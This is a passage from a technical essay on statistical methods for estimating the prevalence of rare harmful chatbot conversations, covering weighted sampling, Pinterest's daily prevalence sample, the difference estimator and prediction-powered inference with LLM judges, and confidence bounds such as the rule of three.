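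If the weights are equal, only about 79,000 of 10 million records enter a reservoir of 10,000, so it needs few updates. But a late arrival can replace any record in it, so reviewers cannot safely start until the day ends. *Sequential Unequal Probability Sampling For Stream Population* (Panahbehagh, Jauslin and Tillé, 2021) describes a method that makes a final decision on each record in order. After each decision, it adjusts the chances of the next few records, down if it selected the record and up if it did not, so that every record keeps its intended inclusion probability.

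Efraimidis–Spirakis keys do not have this property. Efraimidis gives the example of drawing two items from four with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. Proportional inclusion probabilities would be 0.4 for each light item and 0.8 for the heavy one, but the algorithm gives 0.433 and 0.7. It is equivalent to drawing items one at a time, with probability proportional to weight among those that remain, and the heavy item can be chosen only once. Yu (2010) proves in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* that inclusion probabilities under this scheme are always more even than the drawing probabilities, and become more even as the sample grows. R's weighted draw works the same way and, according to *Another way to not sample without replacement* (2024), many of its users do not realise this.

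The error can be large even when the sample contains only 1 record in 1,000, as in the running example. There, the weights from the square-root rule suggest an inclusion probability of 29.1% for a flagged conversation, but the algorithm includes one with probability 25.4%. An auditor who divided by 29.1% would estimate about 884 harmful conversations on average, instead of 1,000.

Cohen's remedy is to save one more number, t, the smallest −ln(u)/w key outside the sample. The auditor then divides each sampled label by 1 − exp(−wᵢt). *Sampling Sketches for Concave Sublinear Functions of Frequencies* (2019) gives a short proof that the result is unbiased. With every other record's random number fixed, record i enters the sample exactly when its key is below the nth smallest key among the others. If that nth smallest key is t, the probability is 1 − exp(−wᵢt). Dividing by this probability gives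 the right expected value whatever the other random numbers are, and therefore also on average over them. When record i is in the sample, the nth smallest key among the others is the t that the auditor saved.

The auditor therefore needs only the weight of each sampled record and a single threshold. If several servers each keep a reservoir, the auditor can merge them by pooling the saved records and keeping those with the smallest keys. Cohen adds that uᵢ can come from a hash of the record's identifier, so the auditor can recompute a key instead of storing it.

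### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest's system is the fullest published example of this kind of sampling. Each day tens of millions of items receive billions of views. For each policy, Dobi and colleagues give item j the weight

wⱼ = (views of j)^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε),

where sⱼ is a risk score from the models that enforce the site's rules. In production ν and γ are both 1, so the weight is views times the score plus a small floor, ε. The floor gives every viewed item some chance of selection. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median, because new posts would otherwise drop out of the frame.

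The computer makes one pass over the log, assigns each item an Efraimidis–Spirakis key, and saves the threshold. A language model then labels the selected items. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* that Pinterest uses the Hansen–Hurwitz formula as an approximation when inclusion probabilities are small. The approximation is least reliable for the most popular items. In a sample of 10,000, an item with 1/10,000 of the total weight has an inclusion probability of about 63%, but the formula weights it as if it were always selected.

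One sample can provide prevalence estimates for many subgroups. Pinterest saves each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of the content. To estimate prevalence in search results, it counts only the views that each violating item received there, divides by the item's draw probability as usual, and then divides the estimated total by all views in search. An auditor could split a chatbot sample by language or model version in the same way. These estimates need no extra labels, but they are much less precise than the overall estimate. If a day's sample contains 800 violating items and a country accounts for 1% of them, that country's estimate uses only about eight items and has a relative standard error of at least 35%.

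The published results for three unnamed policy areas are:

| Policy area | Violating share of sample, compared with sampling by views alone | Labels a day | Smallest detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The last column is the relative change between two seven-day averages that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for this change as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent.

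These detectable changes suggest that violations are not very rare. By the formula, detecting a 5% change requires a daily 95% interval of about ±6.6% of the prevalence. With 10,000 labels, that is possible only if at least about 800 of the sampled items violate the policy. If using the scores has raised the violating share of the sample by a factor of 10.8, at least about 0.75% of views in area C must be of violating content. At the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000, the same system would find about 11 violations a day and could not reliably detect a weekly change smaller than about 45%.

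The rise in the violating share also does not show how many labels Pinterest saved. In the running example, sampling in proportion to a calibrated score raised the harmful share of the sample by a factor of 8,100 but saved no labels. In the simulation from the previous section, going from power 0 to power 1 raised the violating share only from 0.5% to 1.9%, but it narrowed the intervals by 46%, which would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels at power 0.

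### Why a power of 4 did so badly

In the same simulation, the intervals were 2.9 times as wide at power 4 as at power 1, even though 20% of the sampled items were violations. The square-root rule explains both results once we account for what the scores mean and how Pinterest calculates prevalence.

The simulated scores are not calibrated probabilities. A score of 0.2 means about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation, 0.5 means 1 in 200, and 0.8 means 72%. Risk rises far faster than the score, which is why power 1 helps here.

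The simulated estimate is the ratio of violating views to all views, both estimated from the sample. An item's effect on the error therefore depends on Yⱼ − θ instead of Yⱼ, where θ is the prevalence. When all items have equal views, the best sampling probability is approximately proportional to √(pⱼ + θ²), where pⱼ is the item's true probability of violating the policy. This is the square-root rule with a floor, because harmless items now affect the estimated denominator.

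By this rule, an item that scores 0.8 should have about 145 times the chance of one that scores 0.2. Power 1 makes it 4 times, power 2 makes it 16 times and power 4 makes it 256 times, so power 4 works fairly well at the upper end. It works badly at the lower end, where an item that scores 0.05 should have about 84% of the chance of one that scores 0.2 but gets less than 1/200 of it. Items with scores below 0.05 receive about 11% of all views, yet fewer than one sample in four contains any of them. When a sample contains none, the estimated number of views is too low and the estimated prevalence is too high. When a sample contains one, its very large weight pushes the prevalence estimate far down.

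An auditor who takes the denominator from the log avoids this problem. With the simulation's distributions and an exact count of views, the relative standard error would be about 3% at power 4, compared with about 7% at power 1. The log's owner nearly always has that count, so there is seldom a good reason to estimate it.

The best power still depends on a relationship between score and risk that differs between models. A safer approach is to calibrate the score first. Xu and colleagues already do most of this to compare versions of the site in experiments. They divide the scores into ranges and use the daily labels to estimate the share of views in each range that belongs to a category. An auditor could estimate the harmful share in each range and use its square root as the weight, with a floor for ranges where the labels have shown no harm yet.

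### Effective sample size

Pinterest's dashboards also report an effective sample size, a measure due to the statistician Leslie Kish. If aᵢ is the number of views, or of records, that sampled item i stands for, it is

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all the aᵢ are the same, and it falls when a few are much larger than the rest. In the simulation it was 8% of the number of labels at power 2 and about 1% at power 4. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest power that yields enough violating items while keeping the effective sample size above a target.

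Kish's effective sample size is useful for detecting extreme weights, but it can be badly wrong about the precision of a rare-harm estimate. In the running example, 10,000 draws under the square-root rule have an effective sample size of about 9,700, yet a uniform sample would need about 94,000 labels to match their standard error. Drawing in proportion to probability instead gives an effective sample size of about 1,000 but the same precision as 10,000 uniform draws. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it is accurate for outcomes unrelated to the risk score, such as the second kind of harm in the previous section. For the harm that the score predicts, the auditor should compare estimated variances.

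### Accounts first, conversations second

An auditor may want to sample accounts first and then conversations within them, either because a reviewer can judge a conversation better after seeing what else the user asked, or because the question is about people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot logs, drew one sample by conversation and another by user. The first took about 1,000 random conversations from each day. The second took about 250 users at each level of activity, from one active day to 50 or more, and included all their conversations, for a total of 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users. Heavy users deliberately make up a far larger share of the second sample than of the log, so an estimate for all users would need to weight each activity level by the number of users it has in the log.

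Some accounts have far more conversations than others. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 of the 2.6 million users in a newer version of WildChat had 125,495 of its 4.7 million conversations, or about 418 each, compared with an average of 1.8 across all users.

In two-stage sampling, a conversation's inclusion probability is the chance of selecting its account multiplied by the chance of then selecting the conversation. Suppose the auditor selects a accounts with probability proportional to Mₖ, the number of conversations in account k, and reads b conversations from each. The inclusion probability is

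(a × Mₖ/N) × (b/Mₖ) = ab/N,

so every conversation has the same chance, whether its user is active or not. This holds as long as no account is so large that its own probability exceeds 1 or so small that it has fewer than b conversations.

Sampling plans that give every conversation the same chance of selection can differ in precision. In the earlier example, 20 accounts produce all 1,000 harmful conversations. Each has 50 conversations, all harmful, while the other accounts have about five conversations each. Each plan below involves reading about 10,000 conversations.

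| Plan | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|
| 10,000 conversations, uniform | 1,000 |
| 10,000 accounts in proportion to size, one conversation each | 1,000 |
| 2,000 accounts in proportion to size, five conversations each | 2,240 |
| 2,000 accounts, uniform, every conversation | 7,070 |

After one harmful conversation from such an account, the other four add no information, because they are certain to be harmful too. Compared with sampling conversations separately, taking b conversations per account multiplies the variance by about 1 + (b − 1)ρ, the design effect. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike an account's conversations are. For rare harm, it is roughly the chance that a second conversation from the same account is harmful, given that the first one is. Here ρ is 1, so taking five conversations per account multiplies the variance by five. If only a tenth of the conversations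 in the offending accounts were harmful, the factor would be 1.4.

The auditor also has to calculate the standard error from the differences between accounts. Treating the 10,000 conversations in the third plan as separate draws would give a standard error of about 1,000 on average, less than half the true figure, even though the estimate is unbiased.

Dobi and colleagues suggest a two-stage design for estimating the share of users who saw at least one violating item, but leave the details to later work. Reading a few records per user and counting the accounts with a harmful conversation would give much too low a total when such conversations are rare within an account. If an account has one harmful conversation among 50, a reviewer who reads five at random will find it only 10% of the time.

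## The difference estimator

The designs so far use the judge only to help choose which conversations people read. The judge has also made a prediction for each of the millions of conversations that nobody will read, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimator doesn't use those predictions. The difference estimator starts with the judge's total for the whole log and uses the human labels to estimate the error in that total.

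### The formula and its proof

Let fᵢ be the judge's prediction for record i, either a flag (1 or 0) or a probability. The estimator is

estimated T = (sum of fᵢ over all N records) + (sum of (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the sampled records).

The first sum involves no sampling, because the judge has scored every record. The second is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the judge's total error. If the predictions are flags, each missed harm in the sample adds its weight to the estimate, each false alarm subtracts its weight, and a record the judge got right changes nothing.

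Horvitz–Thompson estimates are unbiased, so the expected value of the second sum is Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ), which equals T − Σ fᵢ. Adding the first sum, Σ fᵢ, gives T. The estimator is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is. The proof assumes that every πᵢ is positive and that the predictions do not depend on the sampled labels.

The first sum is a constant, so all the variance comes from the second. Skalnes and Oberst point out that the estimator's error is exactly the error Horvitz–Thompson would make in estimating the total of yᵢ − fᵢ. Under Poisson sampling, the variance is

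Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1),

and with flags only the judge's mistakes contribute to it.

Kawano and colleagues rearrange the formula in a way that makes it more intuitive:

estimated T = (Horvitz–Thompson estimate) + (sum of fᵢ over the log − sum of fᵢ/πᵢ over the sample).

The second bracket is the true number of flags minus the number projected from the sample. If a uniform sample in the running example happens to contain two flagged conversations, those scale up to 2,000 flags, but there are only 1,000. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then probably too high, and the bracket subtracts 1,000 from it.

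The correction does not work for a sample with unknown inclusion probabilities, such as a set of complaints. Kawano and colleagues warn that the judge's errors in such a sample may differ from its errors in the rest of the log, which would leave the estimate biased.

### The running example

In the log of 10 million conversations, the judge misses 100 harms and raises 100 false alarms. With 10,000 labels and uniform sampling, each of these 200 mistakes adds 999 to the variance, for a total of 199,800. The standard error is therefore about 447, compared with 1,000 without the judge's predictions. Without the judge, a uniform sample would need about 50,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

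About 82% of samples contain none of the 200 mistakes and give an estimate of 1,000, which is the judge's total and happens to be correct. Their estimated standard error is zero, so the usual confidence interval is useless. About 8% of samples contain one missed harm and give an estimate of 2,000, and another 8% contain one false alarm and give an estimate of zero. About 0.4% of samples give a negative estimate.

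Half of the variance comes from the missed harms and half from the false alarms. The auditor can remove the false-alarm half by reading every flagged conversation, as in the earlier design. The difference estimator then starts from 1,000 flags, subtracts the 100 false alarms, and adds 1,111 for each missed harm in the sample. This equals the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for that design, so the standard error is 333 with either estimator.

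Once people have read every flagged conversation, the flag adds nothing more, because it is zero for every conversation that remains to be sampled. It also adds nothing more in any stratified sample that fixes how many flagged and unflagged conversations people read. The weighted number of flags in such a sample always equals the true number, so the bracket in the rearranged formula is zero. Weighting and correction use the same information, so an auditor who has used the flag fully in one gains nothing by using it again in the other.

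### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

The difference estimator comes from a 1976 paper by the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. In surveys, the predictions usually came from a simple model based on facts that a census or register held about everyone, such as age and region. The generalised regression estimator, which Särndal and colleagues set out in their 1992 textbook, added a coefficient, estimated from the sample, that controls how strongly the predictions affect the estimate.

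Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao derived an estimator of the same form in 1994 while working on missing data. When people drop out of a medical study, their inclusion probabilities are unknown and researchers have to estimate them. Their method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, is approximately unbiased if either the estimated probabilities or the predictions are right. An auditor who draws the sample knows the probabilities and does not need this protection against estimating them wrongly.

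Prediction-powered inference followed in 2023, in a *Science* paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. It can use predictions from any machine-learning model, even one whose workings are unknown. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the main difference between the two literatures is that survey statisticians mostly estimated means and totals, while most papers on prediction-powered inference also apply the correction to regression coefficients and similar quantities. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combines the two approaches in a survey-weighted version for both means and regressions.

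For a mean or a total, however, the 2023 estimator was not new. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that its formula is identical to the difference estimator's. She also shows that PPI++, a version with a tuning coefficient, is the generalised regression estimator. In language research, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already used an equivalent method in 2018 to correct automatic scores of text quality. With the metrics of the time, it made human labelling only about 10% more efficient.

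Prediction-powered inference has a different target, however, because it usually treats the records as independent draws instead of a fixed log. In the running example, this adds only about 1,000 to a variance of 199,800.

### Tuning the judge's influence

A bad judge does not bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate less precise than using no judge. With uniform sampling, each false alarm and each missed harm adds the same amount to the variance. Without the judge, each harmful conversation adds that amount. The flags therefore help only if there are fewer false alarms and missed harms combined than harmful conversations. Missed harms count toward both totals, so this means more than half of the flags must be correct.

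A judge can fail this test even if it classifies about 99.9% of all conversations correctly. Suppose it flags the same 900 harmful conversations but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 9,999 false positives, so only 8% of its flags are correct. The difference estimator would then have a standard error of about 3,200, more than three times that of an estimate from a uniform sample without the judge.

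The remedy is to multiply every prediction by a coefficient λ:

estimated T = λ × (sum of fᵢ over the log) + (sum of (yᵢ − λfᵢ)/πᵢ over the sample).

Any λ that the auditor fixes in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because λfᵢ is also a prediction. Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 gives Horvitz–Thompson. With uniform sampling, the best λ is the covariance of labels and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions, which is the slope of a regression of y on f. For a rare flag, this slope is almost exactly the share of flags that are correct, so tuning λ in effect replaces each flag with the probability that it is correct. In the running example, λ is 0.9 and the standard error falls slightly, from 447 to 436. For the judge with 9,999 false alarms, λ is about 0.08 and the standard error falls from about 3,200 to about 960, which is slightly lower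 than it would be without the judge.

The best λ can be zero even when a model seems good at the task. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, used language models to predict individual people's survey answers. The best λ was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. In the first dataset, the model agreed with people fairly well on average but could not tell which respondents would give which answer.

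Regression estimation and PPI++ both estimate λ from the labeled sample, which is hard when harm is rare. About 37% of uniform samples of 10,000 contain no flagged conversations, so λ can't be estimated from them. An auditor would do better to take λ from earlier labels, such as the company's past reviews of flagged conversations. A wrong value reduces precision somewhat but causes no bias. If the auditor used 0.5 instead of 0.9, the standard error would be about 591.

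### A judge trained on the sampled labels

Using the new labels to improve the judge breaks the condition that the predictions do not depend on the sampled labels. If the judge memorises every sampled label, it makes no errors on the sample, so the correction is zero and the estimate equals the judge's raw total, however wrong the judge is about the rest of the log. Milder overfitting makes the correction too small. Choosing the best of ten prompts by comparing them on the sampled labels has a similar but probably weaker effect.

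Cross-fitting solves the problem. The auditor divides the log at random into, say, five parts. For each part, the auditor trains a judge on the labels from the other four, uses it to predict the label of every record in that part, and corrects those predictions with the part's own labels. The sum of the five estimated totals is the estimate for the whole log. Under Poisson sampling, the draws in one part are independent of those in the others, so each of the five estimates is unbiased. Mozer points to a related sample-splitting method, Cross-PPI, for prediction-powered inference. An auditor can also avoid the problem by training the judge only on labels from earlier audits.

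### Comparing two models

An auditor who wants to compare two groups, such as two versions of a model, must correct each group separately. Suppose versions A and B each produced half the conversations in the running example, and 500 of each version's conversations were harmful. The judge missed 100 of version A's harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, so it flagged 400. It caught all 500 of version B's and raised 100 false alarms, so it flagged 600.

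The judge's average error over the whole log is zero. If the auditor estimates one average error and applies it to both versions, the correction cancels out of the comparison, and version B still appears to cause 50% more harm than version A. Mozer derives this bias for experiments in which a model scores the outcomes. The bias equals the difference between the judge's average errors in the two groups, and more labels do not reduce it. Estimating a separate correction for each version makes the comparison unbiased, but each correction then uses only half the labels.

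### Sampling where the judge is likely to be wrong

To minimize the variance, the auditor should make πᵢ proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on record i, which is the typical size of that error. The argument is the same as for the square-root rule, with the expected squared error in place of the predicted probability of harm. When the prediction is a flag, the typical error size is the square root of the chance that the flag is wrong.

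*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines unequal-probability sampling with the difference estimator. In the batch version, a fixed model first produces a prediction and an uncertainty score for every record. The auditor then converts the uncertainty scores into inclusion probabilities that add up to the label budget, draws a Poisson sample, and applies the difference estimator to it.

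The table gives standard errors for the running example with about 10,000 labels, all under Poisson sampling. The difference estimator uses the flag as its prediction.

| Inclusion probabilities | Flagged conversations read | Horvitz–Thompson | Difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1,000 | 447 |
| Square root of the chance of harm | 291 | 324 | 321 |
| Square root of the chance that the flag is wrong | 99 | 330 | 319 |
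| All flagged, the rest uniform | 1,000 | 333 | 333 |

The correction matters a great deal under uniform sampling but hardly at all under the other designs. Compared with uniform sampling, sampling conversations according to the judge's likely error roughly halves the number of labels the difference estimator needs. However, it improves on reading every flagged conversation by only about 4%, because the harms the judge misses again limit the gain.

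For yes/no labels, Zrnic and Candès set the inclusion probability in proportion to the chance that the prediction is wrong, without taking the square root. If the judge's probabilities are calibrated and no inclusion probability reaches 1, this gives exactly the same variance as uniform sampling, for the same reason that sampling in proportion to a calibrated risk score did. With 1,000 labels in the running example, both give a standard error of 1,414, while taking the square root gives about 1,010. In practice, Zrnic and Candès mix their probabilities with uniform ones, mainly to guard against overconfident predictions. Mixing also brings the probabilities closer to the square-root rule, and an equal mixture would give a standard error of about 1,155.

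Their experiments covered outcomes much more common than harm. For estimating approval of Joe Biden's political messaging in a Pew survey, the method needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain uniform sample and about 25% fewer than uniform sampling with the same correction, which implies that the correction alone saved about 80%. Choosing respondents well mattered more in a regression of income on age with census data, where the method saved about 80% of labels compared with the plain sample and over 60% compared with uniform sampling with the correction. But with a model trained on only 10 examples, the published savings imply that active sampling needed about a sixth more labels than uniform sampling.

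Setting inclusion probabilities from a language model's stated confidence is risky for the same reason. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used GPT-4o's confidence to choose which news headlines people should check for misinformation, and ran similar tests on political bias and politeness. The model was often overconfident, so some records had very small inclusion probabilities and therefore very large weights. Sampling directly by confidence often gave wide intervals. A version that moved the probabilities towards uniform when the confidence scores were poor was essentially never worse than uniform sampling.

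### Paying for the judge and dividing the labels

The calculations above treat the judge's predictions as free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, ask how to split one budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If people label a random share of the records that the judge scores, the best share is

√[ (cost of a judge's score / cost of a human label) × E / (V − E) ],

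where E is the judge's mean squared error and V is the variance of the human labels. When E is almost as large as V, or larger, the best policy is to stop using the judge.

For a rare harm and a judge that produces flags, E/(V − E) is close to the number of mistakes divided by the number of harmful conversations minus the mistakes. In the running example this is 200/800, or 0.25. If a judge's score costs a thousandth of a human label, people should label about 1.6% of the conversations that the judge scores. Scoring the whole log would cost as much as 10,000 labels. With a total budget worth 20,000 labels, the auditor could compare these options:

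| Use of the budget | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20,000 human labels, no judge | 706 |
| Judge scores the whole log, 10,000 uniform labels | 447 |
| Judge scores a random 1.2 million conversations, 18,800 uniform labels | 335 |
| Judge scores the whole log, people read all flagged and 9,000 others | 333 |

Scoring the whole log is therefore worth the money only if the auditor uses the scores to choose which conversations people read as well as to correct the estimate. Many companies will already have scored the log to filter it, in which case the scores cost the auditor nothing.

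Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies on comparisons between two chatbots, with a small model as the cheap rater and the majority vote of ten calls to a larger one as the expensive rater. Their active policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate the win rate with a typical error of five percentage points. On these comparisons, and on a question-answering task with human labels, choosing records by the cheap rater's uncertainty did only slightly better than choosing at random. The best possible policy, which used the cheap rater's actual errors, often did much better, because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

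Ye and Yoganarasimhan study the related problem of dividing a fixed number of human answers among several survey questions. Their rule gives each question a number of answers proportional to √(w × A / c), where w is the question's importance, A is the variance left after the best correction, and c is the cost per answer. They predicted A for new questions from past surveys. Together, this allocation and the correction reduced mean squared error by 11.4% in one dataset and 10.5% in the other, compared with an equal split and no predictions. The correction alone reduced it by only 3.6% and 1.5%, so most of the gain came from allocation.

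An auditor could use the same rule to divide labels among several kinds of harm, if each needs its own sample. The split depends heavily on how the auditor weights the errors for each harm. Suppose that one harm is 100 times rarer than another and that the judge is equally good at both. To minimise the total squared error of the two counts, the auditor should give the common harm 10 times as many labels as the rare one, but an auditor who cares equally about the percentage error of each count should give the rare harm 10 times as many.

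### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study yes/no scores under uniform sampling. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, they show that the best correction can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Using the judge on more records cannot raise this limit. They also prove that no other unbiased estimator can do better than the tuned difference estimator unless it uses more than the two sets of verdicts.

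When harms and flags are both rare, ρ² is very close to the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) times its recall (the share of harmful conversations that it flags). In the running example both are 90%, so ρ² is 0.81 and each label is worth at most about 5.3 labels used without the judge. For the judge with 9,999 false alarms, each label is worth at most 1.08.

Agreement between the judge and human reviewers is a poor guide to this figure. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can agree with the true labels at any rate from 50% to just below 100%, give the correct total, and still save no labels. Such a judge is easy to build when harm is rare. In the running example, a judge that flagged 1,000 conversations at random would agree with human reviewers on about 99.98% of conversations and give the correct total, but its flags would carry no information about which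 conversations are harmful.

Their best-known result is that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades succeeds at its task. The judge then reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of two. More generally, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, this factor is at most 2/ε.

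In tests on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot replies), the possible gain from yes/no verdicts stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain, but it still stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded. These models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models were tested.

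For harm detection, the model succeeds when its reply is harmless. The theorem's condition therefore holds when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful replies, or equivalently when at most half of its flags are correct. The judge in the running example does not meet this condition. It makes 200 mistakes and there are 1,000 harmful replies, so ε is 0.2 and the limit is 10, well above the actual 5.3. The judge with 9,999 false alarms meets the condition even though it is 99.9% accurate.

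The limit depends more on how rare the harm is than on whether the judge is a more capable model than the chatbot. Recognising a harmful reply may be much easier than the chatbot's own task, and Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible when judging is easier than the task. But if 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 99.99% of the time. As a company makes its model safer, a judge with a constant false-alarm rate becomes less useful for correction.

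Accepting some bias can sometimes reduce an estimator's mean squared error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate jointly with the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, using the labeled sample to restrict those two rates to plausible ranges. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they divided the records into groups by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were few. But for a rare harm, a uniform sample provides little information about the true-positive rate. If the sample contains a single harmful conversation and the judge flagged it, their method would allow any true-positive rate from about 35% to 94%.

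An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of flagged records and divides the result by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In tests on chatbot comparisons, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as those of PPI++. In the running example, the estimator often couldn't be computed, because many uniform samples contain no harmful conversations from which to estimate the true-positive rate.

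The limits in Dorner and colleagues' theorems apply only to uniform sampling, and for rare harms the sampling design matters more than the choice of estimator. With 10,000 uniform labels and the earlier judge that raises 9,999 false alarms, the best correction reduces the standard error only from 1,000 to about 960. If the auditor instead uses the same flags to choose conversations by the square-root rule, plain Horvitz–Thompson weighting gives a standard error of about 347. Each flagged conversation has only an 8% chance of being harmful, so subtracting 0.08 from its label barely changes the label. But a flagged conversation is more than 8,000 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so sampling flagged conversations at a higher rate reduces the error much more.

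## Confidence intervals when harm is rare

An auditor usually reports a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. The earlier sections calculated standard errors using every label in the log, but an auditor has labels only for the sample and must use them to estimate both the total and its standard error. When harm is rare, the estimated standard error can be badly wrong even though the estimated total is unbiased.

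### An interval of zero width

Suppose people read all 1,000 flagged conversations in the running example, 900 of which are harmful, and 9,000 of the other 9,999,000. Each of the 100 missed harms has a chance of about 0.0009 of entering the sample, and the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 0.0009)^100 ≈ 0.91.

In those samples, all 9,000 labels from unflagged conversations are zero. The labels don't vary, so the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 900 to 900, which excludes the true total of 1,000.

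The other 9% of samples contain at least one missed harm. With exactly one, the estimate is about 2,011 and its estimated standard error is about 1,111. The interval then runs from about −170 to 4,190, which includes the true value of 1,000. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true value in about 9% of samples.

Both estimates are unbiased. Over all possible samples, the estimated totals average the true total, 1,000, and the estimated variances average the true variance, about 333². But the estimated variance is zero in 91% of samples and at least 1,111² in the rest, so it is never close to the true variance. An auditor who knew the true standard error would usually report a range of about 250 to 1,550, which includes 1,000. But the true standard error depends on the number of missed harms, which the auditor is trying to estimate.

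The usual interval relies on the estimate being approximately normally distributed. Skalnes and Oberst prove this for large logs, provided that the variance stays away from zero and every inclusion probability stays between two fixed numbers, one above 0 and the other below 1. The running example fits both conditions poorly. Labeling more conversations helps only if it turns up more missed harms. With 500,000 labels on unflagged conversations, the auditor would expect to find five missed harms, and the interval's coverage would be about 88%. With a million labels, coverage would be about 93%.

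### The rule of three

There is an exact bound for a sample that contains no harm. It is the largest rate p at which such a sample would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and people call the approximation the rule of three. With 9,000 harmless labels, the bound is about 1 in 3,000, or 3,330 missed harms among the unflagged conversations. Adding the 900 known harms gives a range of 900 to about 4,230 total harms.

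If the sample contains one missed harm, the exact bound rises to about 4.74/n and the range becomes 900 to 6,170. The range therefore includes the true total of 1,000 in every possible sample. The 95% is the coverage guaranteed in the worst case, a log with slightly more than 3,330 missed harms.

To lower the upper bound on missed harms to 100, people would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm in any of them. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. A sample of that size is likely to contain no harms only if the true number of missed harms is far below 100. In the running example there are 100, so the attempt would probably fail. The sample would contain three of them on average, and finding three would raise the bound to about 260.

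An average over time is easier to bound. Suppose people read 9,000 unflagged conversations a day for 33 days, from daily logs of the same size, and find no missed harms. The upper bound for the whole period is still about 3,330 missed harms, or roughly 100 a day on average, though most of them could have occurred on a single day.

The zero-event bound depends only on how many unflagged conversations people read, so it ranks the earlier designs differently from the standard error.

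| Design, 10,000 labels or draws | Standard error | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Bound on missed harms if none turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| Proportional to probability, with replacement | 1,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
| Proportional to square root, with replacement | 326 | 58% | 3,090 |
| All flagged, the rest uniform | 333 | 9% | 3,330 |

Reading every flagged conversation gives a third of the standard error of a uniform sample but much worse coverage. The uniform sample's interval fails mainly when the sample contains no harm, which happens 37% of the time. The square-root design's 58% coverage is largely due to luck, because it samples only some of the flagged conversations and the resulting noise often widens the interval just enough to reach 1,000. Coverage is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these designs. An auditor would do better to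 choose one with a small standard error and replace the usual interval with an exact bound.

Uniform and proportional draws give the same standard error, but the bound is ten times higher for proportional draws because only about 1,000 of them go to unflagged conversations. An auditor who has to rule out a large number of missed harms should use most of the labels on unflagged conversations.

### Rare errors in company accounts

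Financial auditors faced this problem decades ago. They know the recorded amount of every item in a company's ledger and determine the correct amount for a sample of items, so they can use the difference estimator with the ledger in place of the judge.

In the late 1980s, a US National Research Council panel reviewed the research in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*. In 55 audits of accounts receivable (money that customers owe), the median error rate was 2.4%, so a sample of 100 items would typically contain two or three errors. Researchers had chosen these audits because they contained many errors, so ordinary ledgers may have fewer. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, told statisticians in 1963 that low error rates are a problem because the difference estimator gives an estimated standard error of zero when a sample contains no errors.

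Auditors could avoid this by ignoring the ledger and scaling up the average correct amount. Amounts vary between items, so the estimated standard error is positive even when every item is correct. But the estimate is very imprecise and can differ widely from the recorded total even when the auditor has found no errors. Stringer objected that all samples without errors should lead an auditor to the same conclusion.

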